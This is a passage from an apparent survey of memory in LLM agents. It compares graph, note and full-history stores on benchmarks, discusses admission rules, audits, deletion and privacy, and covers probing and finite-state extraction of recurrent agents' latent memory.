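Eviction explains only part of the change. Between weeks 3 and 9, the graph gained 56 answers relative to the map, and only 16 were about the earliest events. On the other questions, the graph's total rose by 44 and the map's by 4. The full history also did better at week 9 than at week 3, even though there was more text to search, so the later questions may have been easier. It is not clear why the map didn't benefit.

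Nine weeks of history is also only about 5,200 tokens here. The map gives the answering model about 1,180 tokens however long the history is, so it left out material from a record that the model could easily have read whole. A larger token budget would presumably delay the crossover. The result is good evidence that a short test can rank memories in the wrong order, but a developer can't use it to predict when the order will change.

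### A second judge

The answering model and the judge are both Claude models, so Spencer had DeepSeek v3.2 mark the 8,985 answers again. The two judges agreed on 87.9% of them. DeepSeek was much stricter, rejecting 1,029 answers that Claude had accepted and accepting only 54 that Claude had rejected.

The crossover held up. By DeepSeek's marks, the graph gained 24.1 points on the map and gained for all six users (p = 0.031, the lowest value this test can give with six). The comparison between the hybrid and the full history did not:

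| Histories | Judge | Second hybrid (%) | Full history (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Claude | 96.8 | 97.9 |
| Short | DeepSeek | 84.5 | 93.0 |
| Nine weeks | Claude | 93.2 | 88.9 |
| Nine weeks | DeepSeek | 80.2 | 84.0 |

DeepSeek gave the full history a significant lead on the short histories. At week 9 it reversed the order, although that difference could be due to chance. Equally strict scoring of every system would not have changed the order, but on the short histories DeepSeek lowered the hybrid's score by about 12 points and the full history's by only 5. Either Claude scored the hybrid's answers too leniently or DeepSeek marked them down for something in their wording. Spencer planned to have people settle this but had not yet done so. The hybrid's clear advantage is that it reads less, about half as many tokens per question as the full history at week 9.

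The memories also differed in how well they kept track of who had said what. Spencer planted 14 dubious claims, such as demands for payment, in emails that the users received. The graph records these as claims by the sender, and the agent using it never repeated one as fact in three attempts at each. The full history did equally well, since the emails still showed who had written them. The map and the second hybrid each failed on two of the 14, because summarising had removed the distinction between what the user said and what others said. The hybrid also seldom led the agent to say it didn't know. Claude marked 94% of its errors over the nine weeks as specific wrong answers.

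Plain sentences sometimes worked better than graph structure. For questions about what used to be true, a sentence giving both the old and new values led to 79 correct answers out of 81, compared with 72 for separate dated links. The old links reintroduced outdated values into the answering model's input.

Spencer has released the second hybrid's design as an open-source library and so has an interest in how it performs, but the evaluation includes several results that count against the hybrid.

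### Graphs as an index and as a substitute

Hu and colleagues, who work mainly at universities, compared notes with a graph on LongMemEval, a benchmark of questions about long chat histories. Their graph attaches a written description to each person or thing and updates it as new facts arrive. GPT-4o-mini built both memories. The table gives percentages for the benchmark's smaller and larger sets:

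| Measure | Notes, smaller set | Graph, smaller set | Notes, larger set | Graph, larger set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant sessions found in the top five | 92.8 | 96.9 | 72.3 | 82.8 |
| Correct answers from the original sessions | 76.0 | 89.2 | 63.8 | 75.4 |
| Correct answers from the stored entries only | 75.2 | 69.0 | 62.0 | 59.2 |

The graph worked better as an index to the conversations than as a replacement for them. When the answering model read only the graph's entries, it had less information, because an entity's description holds less than a full set of session notes.

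On the smaller set, the graph improved answer accuracy by 13 points, which is hard to explain because its search was only four points better. A version of the notes that also searched the original text found 95.0% of the relevant sessions, but only 75.6% of its answers were correct. When the smaller Llama-3.1-8B model did both jobs, the graph improved answer accuracy by less than one point.

Following the links between entities one step barely changed the search results, and the version in the table doesn't follow them at all. The descriptions mattered more. In tests with the smaller model on the larger set, search found 66% of the relevant sessions with a graph of bare triples, 71% with notes and 77% with a graph that included descriptions. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from gathering everything about a person such as Sarah in one place, which ordinary notes filed by name could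 also do.

*Entity-Memory Graph Retrieval Improves Evidence Coverage in Long-Conversation Question Answering* (2026) also compares a graph with flat vector search, using the same answering model for both, and the graph again retrieved more of the evidence.

### Contests between complete systems

Comparisons of whole systems give less consistent results. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Ready For An Agent-Native Memory System?*, tested 12 systems and found no overall winner. Two of the team work for the company behind MemOS, one of the systems tested. Adding a graph to Mem0 made almost no difference, with exact answers on LoCoMo going from 3.2% to 3.0%. Storing the user's messages instead of summaries of them made a large difference to LightMem, which scored 26.0% on LongMemEval with the messages and 11.7% with the summaries.

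In one test, graphs did best on questions about facts that had changed. Zep, a commercial system that dates its links and marks outdated ones as invalid, scored 44.4%, against 20.0% for both the full history and ordinary vector search. These percentages are consistent with a set of only 45 questions, which would mean 20 right answers against 9. On a different test of changed facts, Zep scored 7% and a single keyword search scored 48%, so dated links evidently do not help with every kind of update.

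Those last two figures come from the benchmark MemoryAgentBench, and Li and colleagues reused them to assess REFIND. Averaged over six tasks, REFIND scored 58.2%. The best graph system, HippoRAG 2, scored 53.2%, a single keyword search 48.8%, Zep 26.6% and Mem0 25.1%. All used the same answering model, but Li and colleagues ran only their own system and took the other scores from the MemoryAgentBench paper. REFIND's higher score also requires the agent to make several model calls for each question.

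Details unrelated to memory structure can decide these comparisons. *MemDelta* (Wang, 2026) compared Mem0 with vector search over the original text on 88 LongMemEval questions. Mem0 scored 72.7%. Vector search scored 61.4% with one embedding model and 73.9% with another, so changing only the embedding model turned a clear win for Mem0 into a tie. The answering model also mattered. Reading the full history beat vector search by 14 points with Gemini 2.5 Flash but lost by 31 points with a Claude Sonnet model, which often answered that the information wasn't there.

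### What structure costs

Omri, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Memory*, measured the cost of memory systems on one graphics processor. The figures below cover building memories from 1.8 million tokens of LongMemEval history and answering 300 questions, with the language model Qwen3-32B:

| System | What it builds | Correct (%) | Time | Energy (kJ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | Keyword index | 47.0 | 16 minutes | 582 |
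| GraphRAG | Graph of entities and relations | 46.0 | 1.8 hours | 2,082 |
| HippoRAG 2 | Graph linking passages, entities and facts | 44.3 | 44 minutes | 1,339 |
| A-MEM | Linked notes | 42.7 | 11.8 hours | 14,864 |
| Vector search | Vectors of text chunks | 39.8 | 14 minutes | 495 |
| Mem0 | Single facts | 32.0 | 4.0 hours | 4,878 |
| Letta | Short core memory and an archive, both managed by the agent | 27.7 | 14.4 hours | 15,429 |

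The cheapest systems are competitive here, but the test probably favours BM25. Each system could retrieve ten entries, but an entry is a chunk of conversation in BM25 and a single fact in Mem0, so BM25 gave the answering model far more text. Omri and colleagues also point out that many of the benchmark's tasks reward exact word matches, and that BM25's lead shrinks or disappears on harder kinds of question.

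Building a memory in advance can make answering faster. Across MemoryAgentBench, Mem0 took about 2.2 seconds per question and BM25 about 7.4, but building Mem0's memory first took about 4,100 seconds. At those rates, Mem0 would need nearly 800 questions about the same history to make up the difference. It was also less accurate, answering 26.8% of questions correctly compared with 55.8% for BM25. Reading a long history in full is slower per question than either method, at about 38 seconds for 360,000 tokens.

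A graph memory isn't necessarily very slow. In Hu and colleagues' larger test, building a graph took 2.1 seconds per session, compared with 0.5 for notes, and each search took 0.57 seconds, compared with 0.24. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison, the two highest-scoring systems, Zep and another graph system called Cognee, took 155 and 117 seconds per question, including construction time. LightMem took under four seconds, but its combined quality score was only a little over half of theirs. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference in time mainly to how much of its store each system reworks when new information arrives.

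*Forget Freely, Grep Later* (2026) takes the low-overhead approach to an extreme by keeping the raw history and searching it with a simple text tool. According to the paper, this works less well when nobody can guess the right search words. It also wastes effort when a summary already contains the answer.

### Five signals for deciding what to store

Systems that do build a separate store have to decide what goes in it, and many leave this to a language model's unexplained judgement. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Memory Admission Control for LLM Agents*, propose a rule that a person can check. Their system, A-MAC, gives each candidate memory m a score:

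S(m) = w₁U + w₂C + w₃N + w₄R + w₅T

Each signal lies between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to 1. A language model estimates U, how useful the memory will be. Simple calculations supply the rest:

- C, confidence, measures how closely the wording matches something in the conversation.
- N, novelty, is one minus the similarity to the closest stored memory.
- R, recency, halves about every 69 hours.
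- T, type, is high for lasting facts such as preferences and low for passing states.

A-MAC stores the candidate if the score reaches a threshold, which was 0.55 after training. The weights can change what it stores. In an invented example, "Sarah is vegetarian" has signals of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 1 and 0.9, and "Sarah is tired today" has 0.2, 1, 0.9, 1 and 0.1. With equal weights they score 0.90 and 0.64, and A-MAC stores both. If type has a weight of 0.6 and the others 0.1 each, the scores are 0.90 and 0.37, and it stores only the first.

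On LoCoMo conversations labelled to show which memories were worth keeping, 41.7% of what A-MAC stored was useful, and it kept 97.2% of the useful candidates. For A-MEM, which relies on a language model to decide what to keep, the figures were 37.1% and 100%. The F1 score, which combines the two measures, was 0.583 for A-MAC and 0.541 for A-MEM. A-MAC's auditable rule therefore did not reduce accuracy in this test, and it took 31% less time.

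The margin is small in absolute terms. The percentages are consistent with a test containing 36 useful memories, in which A-MEM stored 97 candidates and A-MAC stored 84. If so, A-MAC rejected 12 more useless memories than A-MEM, and one more useful one. On the data used for tuning, storing everything already scored 0.529. The results are also inconsistent. When Zhang, Jiang and colleagues split their 225 test samples by type of conversation, A-MAC scored 0.482 on the personal ones and 0.338 on the professional ones. A combined F1 score has to lie between the scores of its parts, so the overall score of 0.583 cannot come from the same set of decisions.

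The language model's usefulness estimate, the least transparent signal, took 97.6% of the running time, yet removing it lowered the score only to 0.560, still above A-MEM's. Removing the type rule lowered it to 0.476. A version that uses only simple calculations might therefore do nearly as well in about 65 milliseconds per candidate instead of 2.6 seconds.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues measured which memories the rule stored, but not how well an agent answered questions with them. Wrongly rejecting a memory matters less if the agent can go back to the original conversation. The agent in *Memorizing Who, Knowing How* follows a written rule that admits only lasting facts about the user, reusable procedures and task results. When a conversation contains none of these, the agent saves the raw text and leaves its notes unchanged.

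## Audits of readable memories

Suppose an assistant says that Sarah lives in Leeds, although its user mentioned in May that she had moved to York. If the memory is readable, an inspector can look for the cause:

| Failure | What the inspector finds |
|---|---|
| Never written | No entry mentions York |
| Written wrongly | An entry says that Sarah is thinking of moving to York |
| Not retrieved | A correct entry about York, which the search did not return |
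| Retrieved and ignored | The correct entry in the model's input, but "Leeds" in its answer |

Besides the memory store, an inspector needs the original conversation to recognise a wrongly written entry, and a record of what the model received to tell a failed search from a retrieved entry that the model did not use. The RoomKG decision logs similarly record which facts an agent dropped.

### How often each failure occurs

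*Know It, Act on It* (2026) describes a way to separate some of these causes. Suppose a user's earlier conversation with an assistant reveals a pollen allergy, but the assistant recommends a picnic in an open field. The experimenters repeat the request with the relevant passage of conversation in the model's input. If the recommendation is now suitable, the search had failed to retrieve that passage. If it is still unsuitable, they state the preference outright. A suitable recommendation at this point shows that the model had failed to extract the preference from the passage. If the recommendation remains unsuitable, the model is failing to apply the preference.

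Yuan, Su and Yao (2026), in *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory*, counted failures on 1,540 LoCoMo questions. They combined three kinds of store (raw pieces of conversation, extracted facts and session summaries) with three search methods, and GPT-5-mini answered from the top five entries. Depending on the combination, the retrieved entries lacked the necessary information for 11% to 46% of questions. The model received a relevant entry but still answered wrongly on only 4% to 8% of questions.

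The larger figure combines facts that the search missed with facts that were never stored. Raw pieces leave nothing out, so their failures must come from the search. With vector search, this kind of failure affected 15.8% of questions for raw pieces, 21.2% for extracted facts and 20.4% for summaries. Lost facts may explain the roughly five extra points for extracted facts and summaries, but rewritten entries may also be harder to find. The count of ignored entries is also uncertain, because a question that needs two facts is included even if the search found only one.

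*MemTrace* (2026) gives examples of failed searches. One store recorded that Calvin had recently bought a Ferrari, but the search returned only vague entries about vehicles and motivation. In another case, a search returned an old count of 27 bird species and missed the updated count of 32. Someone reading either store would find the right fact and might wrongly assume that the assistant had used it.

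In *AMemGym* (2026), failures in writing to memory and reading from it both became more common as conversations grew longer. *Mem2ActBench* (2026) reports that with stronger memory systems, a larger share of failures occur because the model does not use what it retrieved, although missed retrieval remains the most common failure.

### MEMAUDIT and the best possible store

To measure writing separately, Bhargava and Barrento (2026), in *MEMAUDIT*, score a store before any search takes place. They list the pieces of evidence that future questions will need and give each piece r a weight w(r). Every possible entry u has a storage cost and a number a(u, r) between 0 and 1 for how well it covers each piece. The value of a store X is

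F(X) = Σ_r w(r) · min(1, Σ_u a(u, r)),

where u runs over the entries in X. The cap of 1 means that storing the same fact twice earns nothing extra. The final score is

ρ(X) = F(X) / OPT(B),

where OPT(B) is the highest value that any permitted store can reach within the budget B. A permitted store has at most one entry for each experience, such as a message.

One of their examples concerns a user who asks for vegetarian meals when travelling and later says that they are now pescatarian. For illustration, suppose the new diet has a weight of 0.6, the fact that the old preference no longer holds has a weight of 0.4, and the budget is six words:

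| Possible entry | Source | Cost | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| User is vegetarian | First message | 3 | 0 |
| User is pescatarian | Second message | 3 | 0.6 |
| User changed from vegetarian to pescatarian | Second message | 6 | 1.0 |

Storing the two short facts uses the whole budget and gives a value of 0.6. Storing only the change gives 1.0, the best possible value, so the first store scores 0.6. A program that always chose the entry with the most value per word would make the same mistake, because the short pescatarian fact has a value of 0.20 per word and the longer entry about 0.17.

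In 500 generated histories, that rule reached only 26% to 36% of the best possible value at tight budgets. Without entries that mark old facts as outdated, even the best store reached only 52% of the full optimum at the tightest budget reported and 82% at the loosest.

Bhargava and Barrento then scored what three real systems had written for 87 examples based on LongMemEval. They cut each store to the equivalent of 100 words and compared it with the best selection from the system's own entries and the benchmark's candidates. When a simple rule kept the entries that seemed most important, Letta scored 0.73 and Mem0 scored 0.43. With the best possible choice from each system's own entries, Letta would have scored 0.77 and Mem0 0.89. Mem0 had therefore recorded most of the evidence, but the rule's cuts removed about half of its value.

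The researchers cut the memories to fit the limit themselves, because none of these systems normally works within one. Mem0's low score therefore reflects their cutting rule at least as much as Mem0 itself. The same is true of A-MEM's full notes, which scored zero because even the shortest averaged 1,768 words, too long to fit.

The labels seem sound, since using human judgements of coverage changed the scores by only 0.035 on average. But the formula doesn't penalise false entries, so a store that contained all the necessary evidence and a dozen invented entries could still score 1 if everything fitted.

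### True facts, unsupported statements

In *Memory Is a Derivation*, Liu and Zhao (2026) looked for such false entries among 400 memories that language models had written from conversations in two datasets, LoCoMo and HaluMem-Medium. Each memory cited passages as its source. Liu and Zhao first judged each memory from those passages alone, then judged it again with up to 12 more passages that a keyword search found in the earlier conversation.

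A memory counts as supported only if the conversation supports every part of its meaning. For "The user moved to Boston because of the new job", the conversation must show that the user moved to Boston, that there was a new job and that the job was the reason for the move. If it shows only the first two, the memory is unsupported.

| Result | LoCoMo | HaluMem-Medium |
|---|---|---|
| Memories whose cited passages were insufficient | 42.5% | 51.0% |
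| Share of those that the wider conversation supported | 60.0% | 59.8% |
| All memories still without enough support | 17.0% | 20.5% |

More than a quarter of the memories were therefore valid but poorly cited, and an inspector who trusted the citations would reject these memories. Some of the remaining 17% to 21% may also have support that the search missed. Language models made most of the judgements, and people who reviewed a sample agreed with 96% of the judgements in it.

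In one HaluMem-Medium example, the conversation describes Sharon Brown as hoping to set up a sports academy and, separately, as having a supportive social network. The stored memory records that she is actively building the academy and that her network supports the project. The memory reads well, but a reader can find the errors only by comparing it with the conversation.

Language models were poor at catching such errors before storage. Liu and Zhao tested three models with three ways of checking, and the models accepted between 59% and 90% of the unsupported memories. Showing the models more of the conversation helped them keep valid memories with incomplete citations. Gemma's acceptance rate for these rose from 58.0% to 95.5%, but Gemma and Llama also accepted more unsupported memories.

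Scattered facts that make a false statement plausible seem to be part of the problem. The Qwen model accepted 88% of 69 unsupported statements when such facts accompanied them, but only 10% when irrelevant passages of similar length replaced the facts. More detailed checking can cause models to reject valid memories. Asking Gemma to confirm four additional true details reduced its acceptance of valid memories from 93.3% to 2.6%.

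Memories can also become less accurate after storage. As Gemma repeatedly extracted and merged its memories, the share of memories whose time had changed rose from 8.4% to 69.7% by the fourth round. The share in which the status of something as planned, uncertain or real had changed rose from 15.8% to 78.1%. Other conditions also varied between rounds, so rewriting may not explain the whole increase.

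### Recovering a hidden profile

A June 2026 benchmark shares the name *MEMAUDIT* but measures how much an inspector could learn about a user from the memory store. Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026) created 50 simulated users, each with 31 hidden details such as skills, past events and preferences about how an assistant should help. An agent helped each user with 31 tasks, each of which gave the user a natural reason to reveal one detail without naming it. For instance, a request for advice on paying off a loan might reveal how the user feels about financial risk.

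A language model then tried to reconstruct the 1,550 hidden details from the agent's memory, and another graded each attempt from 0 to 1. The reconstruction used either the whole store or only the five entries that the system's own search returned:

| Memory | Tasks completed | Whole store | Five entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 0 | – |
| Every message | 99.9% | 0.624 | 0.503 |
| A-MEM | 99.9% | 0.611 | 0.540 |
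| Mem0 | 99.9% | 0.613 | 0.473 |

Task success could not measure memory here, because the agent could complete nearly every task without it. A fifth system, Mem-T, scored 0.465 with five entries, but its whole store was too large for the model to read.

Ma and colleagues conclude that these systems preserve only a moderate amount of what they could know about a user. But the store that kept every message scored only 0.624, even though it had lost nothing the user said. The shortfall must come from details the user never made clear, or from the models that reconstructed and graded them. By this measure, A-MEM and Mem0 lost almost nothing when they rewrote the conversations.

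The drop in score from the whole store to five entries is better evidence of a memory problem. It was smallest for A-MEM, at 0.07, and about twice as large for Mem0. Past events were especially hard to retrieve, scoring 0.23 to 0.35 with five entries, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for preferences. An event often came up only once, and the hidden detail included its consequences as well as the event itself.

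The benchmark also assigns a cause to each failure, but less reliably. When people checked 30 failures that it had attributed to memory, they found that the user had revealed the detail in only 22.

### Do agents follow what they store?

The simplest test of whether an agent uses its memory is to remove it. *Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports a success rate of 78.2% with a vector memory and 3.4% with no memory. The drop shows that the agent needed something from its memory, but it doesn't show which entries the agent used.

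Changing one entry is more informative. Liu and Zhao gave models the correct memory, a distorted version or no memory, and kept the rest of the input the same. The distorted memory raised the failure rate by 84 to 93 percentage points across three models compared with the correct one. Removing a memory that a question depended on raised it by 93 to 99.5 points. In this test, the stored text determined the answers.

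Zhao and colleagues, whose experiments with altered records were described earlier, found that altering general lessons had a much weaker effect. They tested 13 models in nine environments. The effect was weak even in ReasoningBank, an agent that stores only such lessons. Removing the lessons lowered its success rate on website tasks, but changing their content made little difference, so having some text in that part of the input seemed to help regardless of its content.

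Larger models showed the same pattern. Even raw records had little effect when a model could probably answer without them. On 100 questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA, which require facts from several articles, an agent scored 62% with its normal memory and between 63% and 65% with any of seven alterations to its raw records or lessons.

Lessons could also mislead agents. Zhao and colleagues examined cases where an agent succeeded without its lessons but failed with them. For Qwen3-32B on shopping sites, 79% of these failures happened because the lessons distracted the model from the task. Other agents relied on outdated descriptions of a page or skipped a check because a lesson included the likely result.

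The two sets of results are compatible. Liu and Zhao's questions depended on personal details that the model could not know without its memory, while a general lesson may repeat what the model already knows or contain too little information to change its next action. An inspector can therefore be more confident that an entry matters if it contains specific information found nowhere else in the input.

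### Deleting a fact and its traces

A readable entry is easy to edit or delete, but other entries may contain the same information. In *Forget the Lineage* (2026), a small language model wrote memories from conversations containing 35 secrets. The model copied the exact secret into another memory in 14 cases, and the secret's topic in 22. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) argues that a system should record where each message came from, so that it can delete everything derived from the forgotten content.

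Even that may not be enough, because other messages can reveal a fact that none of them states. *MemCut* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a contract that names a firm, a filing that names the firm's owner and dinner records that name the owner's spouse. Together, they connect the spouse to the contract.

The benchmark contains 456 secrets in long invented conversations. To forget a secret, a system must delete every message that states it and at least one message from every combination that implies it. If messages A and B together reveal the secret, and so do A and C, deleting A breaks both combinations, but deleting B breaks only one. On average, each secret has 16 such combinations, and deleting three well-chosen messages would break them all.

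Zhang, Cao and colleagues first deleted only the messages that stated the secret and everything derived from them. With a store that searches individual messages, the assistant's success rate on questions about the secrets fell from 91–95% to 57–60%. But when they gave the model all the surviving evidence, it could still work out 96–99% of the secrets. Across all five memory designs, the figure was 85–99%.

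A language model then chose ten more messages to delete, out of 20 that the system's search had found. After these deletions, 39% to 76% of the secrets could still be recovered from the surviving evidence, although ten deletions could have removed all the evidence. In the store of individual messages, the assistant's own search led to the right answer for only 8% to 11% of secrets, while the surviving evidence still revealed 41% to 46%. An assistant that no longer answers a question may therefore still hold the information. Testing what the surviving evidence reveals is strict, because someone would normally have to find the right messages first. Finding the right messages was also the main difficulty for deletion, and searching more widely helped more than deleting all of the original 20.

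*Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026) tested mainstream memory systems on a different benchmark and found that none reliably forgot what users asked them to.

Thorough deletion can also remove a lot of useful memory. *Forget the Lineage* proposes encrypting each derived memory with a key calculated from the keys of its sources. Destroying the key to one message makes everything derived from it unreadable. An attacker with all the files and current keys recovered none of 35 secrets, compared with all 35 after ordinary deletion. But when a typical system writes summaries from earlier summaries, each one can depend on more than a hundred messages, so forgetting 1% of messages would erase 74.8% of the derived memories.

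### Rules for forgetting, and their cost

A system can also remove sensitive memories without waiting for a request. In *Forgetful but Faithful*, Alqithami labels each memory with its type, source, size in tokens and sensitivity from 0 to 1. One forgetting rule removes the memories with the lowest values of

(U − λ · s) / w,

where U is the estimated usefulness, s is the sensitivity, w is the size and λ sets how much privacy matters. Suppose λ is 0.5 and two memories each take ten tokens. A diagnosis with a usefulness of 0.6 and a sensitivity of 0.9 scores 0.015. A train time with a usefulness of 0.3 and no sensitivity scores 0.03, so the diagnosis goes first although it is twice as useful. The system logs the reason for each removal, and a request to erase something also follows the links to summaries derived from it.

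Alqithami describes six rules and tested them in simulated conversations with memory budgets from 2,000 to 32,000 tokens. The detailed results cover five of them, leaving out the rule that only merges related memories into summaries. The combined rule removes old memories, merges related ones and then removes those with low scores:

| What the system removes | Overall score | Goals completed | Privacy | Cost efficiency |
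|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random memories | 0.635 | 7.8% | 0.722 | 0.935 |
| Oldest | 0.602 | 6.1% | 0.752 | 0.941 |
| Lowest score | 0.601 | 7.1% | 0.737 | 0.825 |
| Least recently used | 0.590 | 5.8% | 0.780 | 0.887 |
| Combined rule | 0.589 | 6.9% | 0.768 | 0.730 |

The paper's summary reports that the combined rule did best, with an overall score of about 0.911, but the detailed results put it last, at 0.589. Using the stated weights, the scores for its parts add up to 0.589. So few goals were completed that no rule could have scored above about 0.77 overall, which means the two sets of results cannot describe the same measurements.

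Privacy here means the share of risky moments that passed without a violation, such as revealing a sensitive detail. The differences in privacy between rules could easily be due to chance (p = 0.485), so the experiment gives no good evidence that the more careful rules protect privacy better than removing memories at random. The rules differed much more clearly in cost efficiency, which was 22% lower for the combined rule than for removing the oldest memories, although the combined rule completed slightly more goals. The size of the memory budget made no significant difference to any of the separate measures.

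### What users gain from seeing their memories

*On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) argues that people should be able to inspect and edit an agent's memory easily, so that they can correct wrong inferences and remove private information. According to the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026), ChatGPT users can already view, change and delete saved memories. But they have to delete the related chats, files and data in connected apps separately, and the public documentation gives less detail about where derived memories came from.

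Users seldom ask an assistant to save a memory. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) examined real ChatGPT memories and found that users had not directly requested 96% of them. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports almost the same figure, 95.4% of 7,051 memory updates. People who never asked an assistant to remember something may have little idea what it has stored, which strengthens the case for letting them look. But these figures don't measure whether people who look at their memories get better answers or keep more information private.

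Interviews provide some evidence of what people want. In *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), some users of AI companions talked about inspecting, changing or deleting memories. The study describes their experiences and expectations but does not measure the effects of these controls. *MemoSync* (2026) studies how programmers manage a coding agent's memory. Its two comparison interfaces both show the memory and differ only in how people can change it, so comparing them cannot measure the benefit of seeing it.

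None of these studies of deployed assistants measures what users gain from seeing and editing memories. Researchers could measure this by letting some users of an assistant see and edit its memory, while other users of the same assistant can do neither. They could then compare how often the assistant repeats an error, how often it reveals something private and how much time users spend on corrections.

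## Attempts to read latent memories

An LSTM's memory is a list of numbers, so none of the audits above would work on it directly. However, researchers have decoded a puzzle-playing agent's plans up to 50 moves ahead, replaced game-playing networks with small tables of rules, and trained language models to describe another model's internal vectors in English. Latent memory can therefore be read, but each reading takes work, covers only part of what the vectors hold, and can be wrong.

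### Probes and edits

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether an LSTM agent's hidden state h contains Sarah's location. Training a probe takes four steps:

1. Run the agent for many episodes and save h at every step.
2. Label each saved state with the room Sarah was in, using the simulator's records.
3. Train a linear classifier, which gives each room k a score w_k · h and picks the room with the highest score. Only the weights w_k change, and the agent stays as it was.
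4. Test the probe on new episodes, and compare it with a second probe that receives only the agent's current observation.

If the second probe does equally well, the first may be reading what the agent can currently see, not what it remembers.

A probe can decode a fact that the agent never uses, or even one that it never observed. Everyone in RoomKG follows a fixed timetable, so a probe could predict Sarah's location from a state that only counted steps.

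To test for use, the researcher edits the state. If the probe reads "kitchen", the researcher changes h until the probe reads "living room" and then lets the agent continue. An agent that relies on this part of its state should now answer "living room". The smallest edit that raises a score p · h to a target α is

h′ = h + p · max(0, α − p · h) / ‖p‖²,

where ‖p‖² is the sum of the squares of the numbers in p. For example, if h = (1, −1), p = (3, 4) and α = 24, the score has to rise from −1 to 24, and the edited state is (4, 3). Any large disturbance might change an agent's behaviour, so a careful experiment also tries edits of similar size in random directions.

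### Plans in a Sokoban network

The best-studied example is a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player cannot pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network, called a DRC (deep repeated ConvLSTM), has three LSTM layers, each a grid with one vector for every square of the board. It runs all three layers three times before each move. It learned from rewards, without an explicit model of the game.

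Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to predict the direction from which the agent would next enter each square and the direction in which it would next push a box off that square, with "never" as a possible answer to either. Each probe used only the 32 numbers that one layer held for the square, and did far better than a probe given the board itself. The decoded directions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets, and they became more accurate when the agent had extra time before its first move.

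To test whether the agent followed these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's "never" vector to squares on the short route and a direction vector where the long route began. An edit counted as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. Edits to the agent's own path succeeded 90% to 99% of the time, depending on the layer, and edits to a box's path 56% to 81%. Edits with random vectors succeeded about 30% of the time in most conditions. The 200 levels of each type came from only 25 designs, which they rotated and reflected.

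Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran a harder test on standard levels that require long-term planning:

| What the probe predicts | F1 score (%) | Edits that changed the action as intended (%) | Best case (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of the next push from each square | 86.4 | 49.3 | 82.5 |
| Direction the agent will take from each square | 72.3 | 7.1 | 20.7 |
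| Which box the agent will move next | 74.2 | 5.5 | 15.1 |
| Which target it will fill next | 54.3 | 4.6 | 13.2 |

The best-case result for box directions counts as a success if any of the three alternative directions works without trapping the box. The box-direction probe predicted pushes up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy, and editing its reading often changed the push. The next-box probe also predicted well, but editing its reading hardly ever changed what the agent did. From the F1 scores alone, a reader would have thought both facts mattered to the agent.

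An agent may use a fact even if an attempt to edit that fact fails to change its behavior. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, a later paper on the same network, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined the network's 96 channels directly instead of using probes. Each channel holds one number per square, and they found that some channels represent movement in a particular direction. Editing the agent-movement channels redirected the agent 53.2% of the time, compared with at most 20.7% for the earlier probe. The agent had been using the information, but most of the probe's edits had failed to change it correctly.

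Sokoban's board is always fully visible, so these experiments decoded the agent's plan, not its memory of things out of sight. But the agent does carry this plan from one step to the next. When the experimenters erased the previous values of the 59 channels that hold paths, so the network had to recompute them from the current screen, the solve rate fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by only 10.5%, while erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%.

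### From a network to a table of states

A third method replaces the network's memory with a finite-state machine, which has a fixed list of states, an action for each state and a table that gives the next state for every observation. In principle, every recurrent network on a computer is already a finite-state machine. The Atari agents described below had a hidden state of 32 numbers with 32 bits each, which allows 2^1,024 states. As *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) explains, extraction looks for a compact description of such a machine.

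Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, converted the memory of agents that play Atari games into discrete codes. They ran a trained agent and saved its hidden states and the features it extracted from each screen. They then trained two autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input after passing it through a narrow middle layer. One encoded the hidden states and the other the features, and each unit in the middle layer could only be −1, 0 or 1. They inserted the autoencoders into the agent, so its hidden states and features had to pass through these codes. Where this lowered the score, they trained the combined network to match the original agent's action probabilities.

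A middle layer of 64 units allows about 3 × 10³⁰ codes, but the Pong agent produced fewer than 400. Each code that occurred became a state, and a standard algorithm merged states that led to identical behaviour. The ranges in the table cover four sizes of autoencoder:

| Game | Network's score | Machine's score | States before merging | States after merging | What the machine uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
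| Pong | 21 | 21 | 373–383 | 3–4 | The screen only |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 | Neither screen nor memory |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 26–49 | 24–33 | Memory only |
| Boxing | 100 | 97–100 | 1,173–2,621 | 13–14 | Both |
| Breakout | 773 | 377–423 | 1,583–1,898 | 8–11 | Both |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,040–1,430 | 1,495–1,931 | 6–12 | Both |

The extracted machines revealed things that are hard to see by watching the agents play. In Pong, each observation led to the same state whatever had come before, so the agent wasn't using its memory. In Bowling, the agent ignored the screen and repeated a fixed sequence of moves, which can work because these versions of the games are deterministic. The Freeway agent moved up at every step.

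But the agent's use of memory was also simplest in these games. Of the three agents that combined memory with what they saw, only the Boxing agent kept its score. The Breakout machine failed because it did not press the fire button after clearing the first board, a rare moment that the autoencoders reproduced badly. Anyone who relied on the machine to predict the original agent's behavior would have wrongly expected it to get stuck there.

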